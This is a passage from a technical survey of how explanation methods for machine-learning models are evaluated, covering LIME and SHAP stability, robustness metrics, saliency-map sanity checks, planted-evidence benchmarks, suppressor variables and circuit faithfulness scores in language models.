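LIME explains a prediction using randomly altered copies of the input, so two runs on the same input can select different features. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) trained a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) to classify breast tumours from 30 measurements, and ran LIME 100 times on a single tumour. Each run used 1,000 copies and selected five features, but only three features appeared in all 100 runs.

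They compared lists with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. These are the averages over 20 runs on one tumour:

| Features listed | LIME | S-LIME |
|---|---|---|
| top 1 | 0.61 | 1.0 |
| top 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| top 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| top 4 | 0.66 | 1.0 |
| top 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 |

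LIME always ranked the same two features highest, but their order sometimes changed. An index of 0.61 results when one feature ranks first in 15 runs and the other in five.

The researchers' remedy is S-LIME, which, before adding a feature to the list, tests whether the gap between the two best candidates is larger than the sampling error and draws more copies if it isn't. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so halving it takes four times as many. If two features matter equally, more copies won't settle their order, so S-LIME needs an upper limit. LIME was less stable on a network that predicted sepsis from 600 inputs, where its index for the top five features was 0.26 for one patient and 0.18 for another. With up to 100,000 copies, S-LIME raised these to 1.0 and 0.78.

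More copies can make LIME repeatable, but its other settings matter too. In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) ran it ten times on one borrower from a pooled set of Italian loan records. They measured how many features each pair of runs shared, and how often the confidence intervals for a feature's coefficient overlapped. The runs agreed when the settings were well chosen, but produced different explanations for the same borrower when the closeness weights and the penalty on large coefficients were poorly chosen. Visani and colleagues warn that agreement between runs doesn't show that LIME is close to the model. A very heavy penalty, for instance, would make the runs agree by pushing every coefficient towards zero.

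SHAP also depends on sampling. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran it twice on one denied applicant from the German Credit dataset. One run ranked the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. The other ranked savings, the checking account and credit history highest, with no overlap between the two top-three lists. The model, the applicant and the prediction were the same in both runs. The explanations differed mainly because SHAP filled in removed features using a different random sample of 100 past applicants each time. Even high-confidence predictions like this one could have unstable explanations.

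Replacing the random sample with a fixed summary of the data (the centres of its main clusters) made SHAP more repeatable, but the resulting explanations could be far from those computed with the full training data. The summary had changed the reference against which SHAP measures each feature's contribution.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, reported more favorable results for SHAP than Hwang and colleagues did. They ran each method 50 times on 50 inputs from each of four data sets and counted how many of the top-ranked features had attributions that stayed clearly apart from one another across runs. SHAP generally did better than LIME, and on two data sets it returned practically identical numbers every time. The results probably differ because Hwang and colleagues deliberately redrew the reference sample for each run, whereas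 Conti and colleagues gave the methods a common set of background data. Whether SHAP is stable thus depends partly on whether the tester counts the choice of reference sample as part of the method.

The number of separated features also depends on the model. In simulations with known importances, it fell when more features had importances within the same range. Even a good explanation method will separate few features in a model that relies about equally on ten.

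### Changing the input slightly

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argued that similar inputs should have similar explanations, and proposed a way to measure this. Write φ(*x*) for the attribution of input *x*. The local Lipschitz estimate is

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

The stability measure is the largest change in the explanation, relative to the change in the input, among inputs within a distance ε of *x*. A lower value means a more stable explanation. For categorical data, where tiny changes make no sense, the comparison included only real test cases close to *x*.

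Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's experiments gave early evidence that LIME and SHAP can be unstable. On a small artificial data set, both methods gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points. On handwritten digits, a little random noise barely changed the network's predicted probability but dramatically changed some explanations, especially LIME's. In one photograph of a dog, a search found an almost invisible change that moved the predicted probability of the breed from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but produced a very different gradient heat map. They concluded that methods based on perturbations, such as LIME, were generally less stable than methods based on gradients.

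Sampling noise can also affect the ratio for LIME. Its explanations may differ between two runs on the same input, and dividing a difference of that size by the tiny distance between two nearby inputs gives a huge number. To isolate the effect of the input, a tester has to fix LIME's random draws or use many perturbed copies of each input.

Even without random sampling, a high ratio need not indicate a mistake. Suppose a model outputs the larger of two inputs, max(*x*₁, *x*₂), and the explanation is the gradient of that output. At (1.00, 0.99) the output is 1.00 and depends only on *x*₁, so the gradient is (1, 0). At (0.99, 1.00) the output is still 1.00 but depends only on *x*₂, so the gradient is (0, 1). The explanation has moved by √2 and the input by 0.01 × √2, which gives a ratio of 100. With inputs ten times closer together, the ratio would be 1,000. Yet both explanations correctly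 give the slope of the output at their own points.

An explanation that returned (0.5, 0.5) for every input would have a perfect ratio of 0 but would not show which feature the model was using. A stability score therefore means little until a fidelity test has shown that the explanation describes the model.

### What to divide by

The ratio has no upper limit at a jump like this one, and the same thing happens with the gradients of many ordinary neural networks. Yeh and colleagues therefore left out the division. Their max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation within a chosen radius *r*:

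$$\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|$$

For the maximum model it is √2, or about 1.41, however close the two inputs are, if both lie within the radius. Testers can estimate it by making random changes to the input. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, used 20 changes per input on 32 data sets and also recorded the average, since one bad case determines the maximum. Twenty random changes may still miss the worst case. Across all their metrics, including robustness, explanation quality seemed to depend more on the data set than on how well the model predicted.

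Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, objected that distance between inputs is the wrong comparison. Two inputs can be close and get the same predicted class although the network processes them differently, and then the explanation should differ. Their relative stability metrics use the percentage change in each attribution and compare only inputs with the same predicted class. The version closest to the Lipschitz estimate is

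$$\text{relative input stability}=\max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\dfrac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|}{\max\left(\left\|\dfrac{x-x'}{x}\right\|,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

where ε_min is a small number that prevents division by zero. The other two versions change what goes below the line:

| Metric | Change in the explanation | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate | absolute | distance between the inputs |
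| Max-sensitivity | absolute | nothing |
| Relative input stability | percentage | percentage change in the input |
| Relative representation stability | percentage | percentage change in the network's internal values |
| Relative output stability | percentage | change in the network's raw output scores |

Despite the names, a higher value on any of these metrics means a less stable explanation.

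Dividing by the change in internal values can reduce the penalty for a justified change in the explanation. A network could compute the maximum as *x*₂ + max(*x*₁ − *x*₂, 0). Between the two inputs above, the second term falls from 0.01 to 0, a 100% change, while the inputs change by about 1%. The metric would therefore penalize the flip of the gradient less. But a network that computed the same maximum by other steps could get a different score.

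Dividing by the change in output makes the problem worse here. The output doesn't change, so the divisor is ε_min, and how bad the exact gradients look depends on the value the tester chooses for it. Percentage changes are also undefined when an attribution is zero, and both gradients contain a zero.

When Agarwal and colleagues applied their metrics to three data sets about people, including German Credit, no method was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, did best on the representation and output versions. This result depends largely on the amount of noise, which the user sets. For the maximum model, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 turns the two gradients into roughly (0.53, 0.47) and (0.47, 0.53), and the ratio falls from 100 to 5.6. Doubling the noise halves the ratio to 2.8. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation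 and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a general bound of this kind for SmoothGrad and for a variant of LIME. A user can therefore improve the stability score by increasing the noise until the explanation is nearly the same everywhere.

Smoothing can, however, make an explanation more accurate for larger changes. Suppose *x*₁ falls from 1.00 to 0.50 while *x*₂ stays at 0.99. The output drops by only 0.01, because *x*₂ takes over. The exact gradient predicts a drop of 0.50, and the smoothed one predicts about 0.26, which is closer but still wrong. Only the exact gradient is right for a very small change in *x*₁.

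Some smoothing can make explanations both more stable and more faithful. When Yeh and colleagues smoothed the gradient on handwritten digits, its max-sensitivity fell from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity, the error in predicting changes in the model's score, fell from 4.12 to 1.84. But on ImageNet, the attribution with the lowest infidelity, 0.04, had the highest max-sensitivity of those tested, 1.33, so ranking the methods by stability alone would have put the most faithful one last.

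Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola themselves doubted that one rule suits every purpose. If an image classifier relies on background noise in some pictures but not others, a developer looking for faults wants the explanation to include that noise, even if this makes the explanation less stable. Someone who hopes to learn about the objects in the pictures may prefer an explanation that is more stable than the model.

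### The Feature Attribution Stability Suite

Small random noise is also an unrealistic test for photographs, which people crop, brighten and compress. In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) tested heat maps under five more ordinary changes: a 15-degree rotation, a 20-pixel sideways shift, a 50% increase in brightness, visible noise and heavy JPEG compression. They computed about 6.4 million explanations, using four explanation methods, four network architectures and about 70,000 images from three collections.

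They kept a pair of images only if the network predicted the same class for both. This is sound because an attribution explains the score for a particular class, and a heat map for "dog" ought to differ from one for "wolf". For each remaining pair they computed three scores. Structural similarity compares local patterns of light and dark in the two heat maps. Rank correlation compares how the two maps order all the pixel values by importance, and is rescaled so that 1 means the same order and 0.5 means no relation. The Jaccard index measures the overlap between the 100 highest values in each map, out of 150,528. The overall score is the plain average of the three.

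| Method | Structure, ImageNet | Rank, ImageNet | Top 100, ImageNet | Overall, ImageNet | Overall, CIFAR-10 | Overall, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 | 0.717 | 0.671 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 | 0.540 | 0.444 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 | 0.494 | 0.426 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 | 0.368 | 0.320 |

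GradientSHAP estimates Shapley values from gradients. COCO is a collection of everyday scenes with several objects in each. The four methods ranked in the same order on all three collections, and the choice of method affected the overall score about twice as much as the choice of architecture.

Grad-CAM's lead is large, but part of it probably comes from how coarse its heat maps are. It typically computes a grid of seven by seven cells and enlarges it to the size of the image, so each cell is 32 pixels wide and small movements hardly show. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar make a similar point. They compared the heat maps pixel by pixel without turning the rotated ones back, so a sharp heat map that followed a rotated object perfectly would lose points, while one that always marked the centre of the picture would score very well. This also weakens their finding that rotations and shifts (average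 score 0.497) disturb explanations more than changes in brightness and noise (0.557).

LIME ranks last only because of its structural similarity score, without which it would rank above GradientSHAP on all three collections. On the top 100 values alone, LIME also scores higher than Integrated Gradients. On ImageNet, neither LIME nor Integrated Gradients preserved much of the order. Unrelated rankings get a rank score of 0.5, so LIME's 0.582 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.16, and Integrated Gradients' 0.603 to 0.21.

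Before filtering, the prediction changed in up to 99% of the suite's pairs. On average, 0.1% of images kept their predicted class after the sideways shift, 0.8% after brightening and 1.0% after compression, compared with 30.9% after rotation and 34.5% after added noise. These rates are hard to generalise from. The researchers took networks trained on ImageNet's thousand classes and applied them, without further training, to CIFAR-10's tiny pictures, enlarged sevenfold. For COCO, they replaced the final layer with one for 80 categories and apparently left it untrained, which would make the predictions close to arbitrary.

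The published rates are also inconsistent. The average for ImageNet is 63.3%, but even the highest rates reported for the five changes average only 40.8%. The argument for filtering doesn't depend on these figures, though. If anything, the filter is too weak, because it would keep the two inputs to the maximum model, which produce the same output even though the correct explanation flips between them.

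### Retraining the model

Developers can train many models that are about equally accurate, which is called the Rashomon effect. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects explanations. They trained neural networks in groups of 100 on three tabular data sets and two image collections. Within each group they varied just the starting weights, just the order of the training examples, just dropout (which switches off random parts of the network during training), or all three.

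Apicella and colleagues then took the models close to the best accuracy and compared attributions wherever two of them predicted the same class for the same input. They used four explanation methods and found that such models could still have different top features. On the tabular data, changing the starting weights generally produced the least agreement between attributions. It also tended to leave fewer models near the best accuracy, so having few good models doesn't mean their explanations will agree. They caution that differing attributions don't prove that the models compute their answers differently.

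Sometimes the difference is real. If a lender's two credit bureaus have always agreed, as in the earlier example, one trained model may rely on the first bureau's report and another on the second's. The two models make the same predictions on all the past data, but an accurate method should explain them differently. A tester can confirm the difference by changing only the first report, which changes only the first model's score.

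Spieker and colleagues applied a check of this sort to their models of house prices and wine quality, which were nearly equal in accuracy. If two models had different top features, each should have been more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model was. With SHAP, the top features differed in 10% of comparisons for houses and 12% for wines. The check failed in 76% of those cases for houses and 66% for wines, close to what random attributions would produce. The researchers suggest that many of the differences came from SHAP rather than the models.

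Spieker and colleagues may have judged SHAP too harshly, because correct SHAP values can also fail this check, depending on the reference value. LIME ranked the same feature first for nearly every model, but they couldn't tell whether that feature really dominated or LIME was obscuring differences between the models.

A tester should also measure how much explanations vary when the model stays the same. Hwang and colleagues did this by rerunning SHAP on one trained model, and they measured the effect of retraining separately by keeping SHAP's settings fixed. Retraining generally changed the explanations more on data sets with 392 and 988 records, while rerunning SHAP changed them more on two data sets with about 45,000 records each. With a large data set, the explanations of two retrained models may therefore differ mainly because SHAP drew a different sample.

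Real differences between models matter to the people who receive the explanations. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares different types of model that make the same predictions, and reports that the advice a person gets about what to change, and by how much, depends on the type of model. In the example of the two bureaus, persuading the first bureau to correct a bankruptcy recorded by mistake would help an applicant only if the lender used the model that relies on that bureau's report.

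## Randomised networks and planted evidence: tests with a known answer

Removal and stability tests evaluate an explanation without a correct one to compare it with. Sometimes researchers can design a test so that they know part of the answer in advance. If they randomise all of a network's learned weights, its explanations should change. If they build the data so that only one feature can predict the label, an accurate model must be using that feature, and an explanation that leaves it out is wrong.

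### Overwriting what a network has learned

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, computed heat maps for a trained network, replaced the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and computed the heat maps again. They then randomised the remaining layers one by one, working back towards the input, until no learned weights were left. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Such a network can exceed 95% accuracy on its training images only by memorising them, and it does no better than guessing on new ones. An explanation that looks the same for this network as for a properly trained one cannot depend on the link between images and labels.

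"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" used Inception v3 for ImageNet photographs, randomising the network in 17 steps, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. It compared heat maps by structural similarity, by the similarity of their edge patterns, and by rank correlation, computed both with the signs of the attributions and with only their sizes.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their heat maps changed along with the weights. Guided Backprop failed because its heat maps stayed almost the same however many layers were randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backprop's heat map by Grad-CAM's, failed for the same reason. Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input gave mixed results. The rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as randomisation began if the heat maps kept their positive and negative signs. It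 stayed high when only absolute values were compared, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several steps of randomisation. The outline remained because both methods multiply by the pixel values. In a picture of a digit, for example, the background pixels are zero, so the product is zero everywhere outside the digit even if the other factor is noise.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a fixed filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. Its output looked strikingly like some of the heat maps, and Guided Backprop's were among the closest. The team traced the resemblance to the structure of image networks. In a network with a single layer of small filters, the gradient at a pixel depends on which neurons around it are active. That pattern is the same across a plain surface but changes at an edge, so edges show up even when the weights are random.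 A person who sees the outline of the right object in a heat map may then mistake it for evidence about the network.

Passing the test shows that a heat map depends on what the network learned. Fidelity requires this, provided that the randomisation changes how the network behaves, but it also requires much more. A perfect heat map with its ranking reversed, so that the least important pixel comes first, would respond to the weights exactly as much as the original, so it would get the same rank correlations and pass too. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity after randomisation for a new image classifier and infers that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", which is more than the test shows.

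### When a heat map should stay the same

A failed test is also hard to interpret. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A correct heat map for the trained network marks the digit, and a random network may well respond to it too, so the two maps can look alike even if the method is sound. ImageNet photographs, which mostly show one centred object, may have the same problem.

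Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the image. In one, they joined pairs of small ImageNet photographs. One photograph, such as an espresso, determined the label, and the other, such as a baboon, was irrelevant. The trained network classified about 77% of test pairs correctly. In the examples they show, Guided Backprop highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. In another task, they added shapes to digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, each with 99% accuracy. Guided Backprop highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. They present example heat maps without similarity scores, which is weak evidence for ranking methods, but a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that Guided Backprop's heat maps do not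 depend on the model.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that even a faithful heat map should stay partly the same when the network is randomised. Randomising from the output downwards leaves the early layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the plain surface of a lake in a photo, for example, no later layer can respond to it, so the lake should stay blank in the heat map.

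Strong signals also tend to remain influential after randomisation. Suppose every neuron in one group is at least ten times as active as any neuron in another group of the same size. Binder and colleagues calculate that the weaker group then has at most about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one. They also randomised single layers in a network with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. The network's scores for the thousand ImageNet classes remained clearly correlated with the old scores. A heat map that changed completely would misrepresent a network that had changed only partly.

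The similarity score itself favours noise. Structural similarity includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of matching patches in the two heat maps, σ_AB is their covariance and *C*₂ is a constant. If both maps are independent random noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero unless the maps are almost flat. The test counts low similarity as success, so noise gets a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which probably accounts for some of their success.

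Binder and colleagues became suspicious of the randomisation test because it contradicted their removal tests. They replaced the highest-ranked patches of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies and found that Guided Backprop and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did substantially better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. This doesn't settle which methods are best, since ROAR's original ranking put Guided Backprop below the other two. Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomisation test can show whether a heat map responds to the weights at all, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass.

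### Repairing the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two new versions of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT averages the explanations of 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing them, which removes much of the noise that inflates the scores of gradient methods. The researchers also randomised the network from the input end, so that trained early layers could not keep passing signals to random later ones. The averaging reduced the largest gap in structural similarity between methods only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

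Efficient MPRT doesn't compare the two heat maps pixel by pixel. It measures how much more disordered the attributions become when the whole network is random:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)},\qquad \xi(e)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

Here *e* is the heat map for the trained network, *ê* is the heat map for the random network, and *p*ᵢ is the share of pixels whose attributions fall in the *i*th range of values. A higher score is better. Random noise is equally disordered before and after randomisation, so it should score about zero. In this version of the test, Guided Backprop ranked above the gradient methods that had beaten it in the original. Noise generally ranked lower than before, although in some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked even lower.

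The formula counts how many pixels have each value, not where they are. If randomising the network moved every highlighted pixel from a dog to the grass, the disorder would not change and the method would score zero, even though its heat map depends on the weights.

Hedström and colleagues also rated the tests on a scale from 0 to 1, based on whether their results stayed stable under trivial disturbances and changed under serious ones. The better of the two new versions rated higher than the original in all 16 comparisons, sometimes by very little, and the highest rating was 0.74. The explanations from every method they tried, including Guided Backprop, changed to some degree when they randomised the network. If the test is valid only as a yes-or-no check, it cannot distinguish between these methods.

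### Planting the evidence

To find out more, testers need to know which features the model depends on. Yona and Greenfeld knew this for their paired photographs, because the network could reach high accuracy only by using the right photograph. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes how to modify existing data, such as medical images, so that testers know this too. The procedure reassigns the labels to weaken their connection with the original features, then adds a mark, such as a watermark, that predicts the new labels. If the labels were still the original diagnoses, a model could use the medical features instead of the watermark.

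Suppose a coin toss decides the label of each image and a watermark shows the result. A model that ignores the watermark will be right about half the time on new images, so a model that is right 95% of the time must be using it. The tester knows which pixels the watermark changed and can check whether the attribution falls on them. However, the model may use only a corner of the watermark, and an attribution that marks just that corner would be correct but look incomplete.

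A test can rely on knowing only which of two features matters more. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) compared attributions between pairs of models and pairs of inputs for which this order was known, and found that some methods were more likely than others to assign too much importance to unimportant features.

*A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods* (Moustafa, 2025) uses twelve rules that turn features in tabular data into a yes-or-no label. The simplest rule uses a single feature, the others include sums of squares and clusters, and together they use 48 features. Each data set has 10,000 rows divided into groups. One rule generates the labels in each group, and the data set includes a record of the features behind every row's label. Moustafa generated 4,082 data sets from different combinations of rules,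 trained a standard model on each, and kept eleven that covered the full range of the models' performance.

One part of the score is completeness, the share of the recorded features that an explanation finds. Another is conciseness, which Moustafa defines in two ways, so the score depends on how the tester counts mistakes even when the answer is known. Suppose a row's rule uses five features and the explanation names ten, including all five. Completeness is 100%. Conciseness is 88% if it is defined as one minus the false positive rate, because the explanation wrongly names five of the 43 irrelevant features, but 50% if it is defined as the share of named features that are correct.

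Moustafa used the data sets to compare LIME with Anchor, a method that explains an output with an if-then rule. He reports in general terms that the two had different strengths and that the complexity of the data affected their fidelity. However, the record describes how the labels arose, which may differ from how the model predicts them. Unless a row's features reveal its group, the model can't identify which rule applied and has to use features from several rules. On the hardest data sets the model has probably not learned the rules well, so an accurate explanation of its output could get a poor score, and these data sets have the most weight in the overall score.

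*AllotNet* (2026) uses planted effects to test a model of moral judgement about humanitarian aid that is designed to be interpretable without a separate explanation method. The pass marks were fixed before training. For example, the model's ranking of seven criteria had to have a rank correlation of at least 0.85 with the planted ranking and the same top three criteria. Researchers testing explanation methods could also fix pass marks in advance, so that they couldn't choose a convenient threshold after seeing the results.

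Planted evidence is usually simpler than real evidence. *AttributionLab* (2023), which uses a fully synthetic test setting, acknowledges that the setting may appear primitive compared with real data sets and the networks trained on them. A method that finds a planted watermark may therefore still miss a tumour, though one that can't find the watermark is unlikely to be reliable on tumours either.

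### A feature that only cancels noise

A planted test also needs a rule for features that help the model without being related to the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a model can predict the disease better if it uses age to correct the blood pressure reading. Age is then a suppressor variable, meaning that it has no statistical association with the disease but removes irrelevant variation from a feature that has one.

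In a minimal version, the target is *z*, the first feature is *x*₁ = *z* + *n* and the other is *x*₂ = *n*, where *n* is noise unrelated to *z*. The best model is *x*₁ − *x*₂, which always equals *z*. Suppose *z* and *n* are each 1 or −1 with equal probability:

| Case | Target *z* | Noise *n* | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Model output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
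| C | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

*x*₂ alone does not help predict *z*, which is equally likely to be 1 or −1 whatever *x*₂ is. Yet the gradient is (1, −1), which gives the two features weights of equal size. In case B, SHAP with the average input as its reference gives *x*₁ a value of 0 and *x*₂ a value of 1, attributing the output entirely to the feature unrelated to *z*.

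The suppressor's weight can be even larger than that of the informative feature. In a more general example by Haufe and colleagues, the noise in the two features has standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂ and correlation *c*. For every unit of weight on *x*₁, the best linear model puts a weight of

$$-c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

on *x*₂. The less *x*₂ varies, the more the model must magnify it to cancel the noise in *x*₁.

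A removal test would support crediting *x*₂. Replacing *x*₂ with its average of 0 leaves the model with *x*₁ alone, which can't distinguish case B from case C. Accuracy falls from 100% to 75% if the model guesses when its output is 0. Retraining without *x*₂ doesn't help, because the best new model also gets 75%. Haufe and colleagues therefore argue that fidelity metrics share the limitations of the methods they are supposed to check. The twelve noise features in ROAR's artificial data were also suppressors for the original model, but the researchers treated ranking them highly as a mistake.

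### True to the model or true to the data

Haufe and colleagues propose that explanations should satisfy the statistical association property, meaning that any feature a method marks as important must be statistically associated with the target. They list the gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME, SHAP and LRP among the methods that violate it. They argue that such explanations can mislead people who rely on them. A doctor who sees age named as a reason for diagnosing a disease unrelated to age may reject a sound model, a danger that *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) also describes. An auditor who sees weight on an applicant's sex may conclude that a hiring model favours one sex, when the model may be using sex to remove irrelevant differences between the sexes from another feature. *Scrutinizing XAI* cautions that the practical effect of suppressors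 is hard to estimate and may vary considerably between fields.

*x*₂ arguably deserves credit because the model's formula contains it. Entering the wrong age changes the output, and deleting age because it is unrelated to the disease would make the model worse. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs a list of all the features the model uses. But they question whether the model in the minimal example "uses" *x*₂ in any ordinary sense, since its output is statistically independent of *x*₂.

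The two sides are considering different changes. If the noise *n* changes, both features move together and the output stays the same. If someone edits *x*₂ in the record and leaves *x*₁ alone, the output changes. An explanation that credits *x*₂ correctly describes the model's formula, and so the effect of the edit, but it is misleading about the effect of a change in the noise. It is also wrong to read the credit as information about the target.

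SHAP has to take a position on this when it defines the score *v*(*S*) for a set of known features *S*. Sarpong and Commey write the two main options as

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X'_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

$$v_{\text{conditional}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

The marginal version keeps the known features and fills in the rest from reference data, even if the combination could never occur. The conditional version averages only over inputs that share the known values. The two agree only when the features are independent. Researchers often describe the marginal version as true to the model and the conditional version as true to the data.

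The calculation for case B used the marginal version. With the conditional version, knowing either feature alone leaves the expected output at 0, while knowing both gives 1, so each feature gets half. In case A, *x*₁ = 2 is enough to identify the target, so *x*₂ gets nothing. The conditional version gives the suppressor less credit in these cases, but doesn't always reduce that credit to zero.

The conditional version can also credit a feature that the model ignores. For example, when the two bureaus always agree and the lender's model reads only the first one's report, the marginal version gives the second report no credit. The conditional version gives each report half the credit, because knowing either one is enough to predict the model's output.

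Haufe and colleagues favour a method called Pattern, which relates each feature separately to the output of a linear model. In the minimal example, the covariance with the output is 1 for *x*₁ and 0 for *x*₂, so Pattern correctly assigns no importance to the suppressor. In the example with two bureaus, however, it assigns the report the model doesn't use as much importance as the one it does.

Haufe and colleagues want researchers to define formally what an explanation is for before they design or test a method. Anyone building a test with planted evidence has to make the same decision before choosing which features count as correct. SHAP credits the suppressor and Pattern leaves it out, so SHAP scores lower if the correct features are those associated with the target, and Pattern scores lower if they are those in the model's formula.

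## Circuits and written explanations of language models

A feature attribution traces an output back to parts of the input, but researchers who study language models often want to know how the model gets from one to the other. Some look for a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections thought to carry out one behaviour, such as adding two numbers. Others describe in words what a part of the network responds to, or why the model gave its answer. Researchers test circuits by removing parts of the network, much as they test feature attributions by removing parts of the input. They test written explanations by checking what a reader can predict from them.

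### Scoring a circuit

The small language model GPT-2 completes the text "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" with "John". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, and its circuit is among the most studied. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) describes the network as a graph of 144 attention heads, which move information between words, and twelve further processing layers, with roughly 32,000 connections between them. A circuit is a small part of this graph.

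To score a circuit, a tester runs the model on a prompt and replaces the signal on every connection outside the circuit. The replacement can be the signal recorded while the model read another prompt (resampling), an average over many prompts, or zero. The components inside the circuit still compute as usual, but some of their inputs have changed. The tester then compares the output with the intact model's, often using this score:

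$$F(S)=-\mathbb{E}_{x}\Bigl[\sum_{y}p_M(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_M(y\mid x)}{p_S(y\mid x)}\Bigr]$$

Here *S* is the circuit, *x* a prompt and *y* a possible next word. The intact model assigns *y* probability *p*_M, and the circuit assigns it *p*_S. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Because of the minus sign, higher scores are better, and the highest possible score is 0.

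Suppose the intact model gives "John" a probability of 90% and "Mary" 10%. A circuit that gives 80% and 20% has a divergence of 0.037, and one that gives 60% and 40% has a divergence of 0.226. If cutting every connection leaves the two names equally likely, the divergence is 0.368. Khadka divides each circuit's divergence by this last number and subtracts the result from 1, so an empty circuit scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The two circuits score 0.90 and 0.39.

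The replacement value has the same role as the reference value in SHAP, and the choice of value can determine the test's result. For example, a component in the circuit might receive a signal of 0 or 1 from inside the circuit and a constant signal of 5 from outside, add them, and pass on any amount above 5. Resampling and averaging both leave the outside signal at 5, so the component works normally. Replacing that signal with zero keeps the total at or below 1, so the component passes on nothing and the circuit looks useless, even though it contains the right component.

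Miller, Chughtai and Saunders documented this sensitivity in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024). Seth, Gosalia and colleagues write in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) that changing the replacement can even reverse the ranking of circuit-search methods, so their software reports six checks on a circuit.

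### When the score prefers the worse circuit

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues asked whether the worse of two circuits of the same size could get the better score. They scored each circuit on 100 prompts and then checked its behaviour on 100 new ones. On most tasks, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model, even when that answer was wrong.

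They used fourteen tasks. For four of them, other researchers had already published circuits in pretrained language models: identifying indirect objects, completing a range of years ("Greater-Than"), completing a Python function's documentation, and forming acronyms. The other ten came from InterpBench, a collection of small models, each trained to implement a known circuit.

Geng and colleagues first made the competing circuits by hand, without a search method. They replaced between one component and 75% of the components in the published or known circuit, keeping its size fixed. Under resampling, the worse of two edited circuits got the better KL score in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs on the four language-model tasks, and in 0.7% to 16.3% on InterpBench. When zeros replaced the resampled signals, the rate on Greater-Than rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, no better than chance. In the misranked pairs, the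 circuit with the better KL score did an average of 25.5 percentage points worse on the new prompts.

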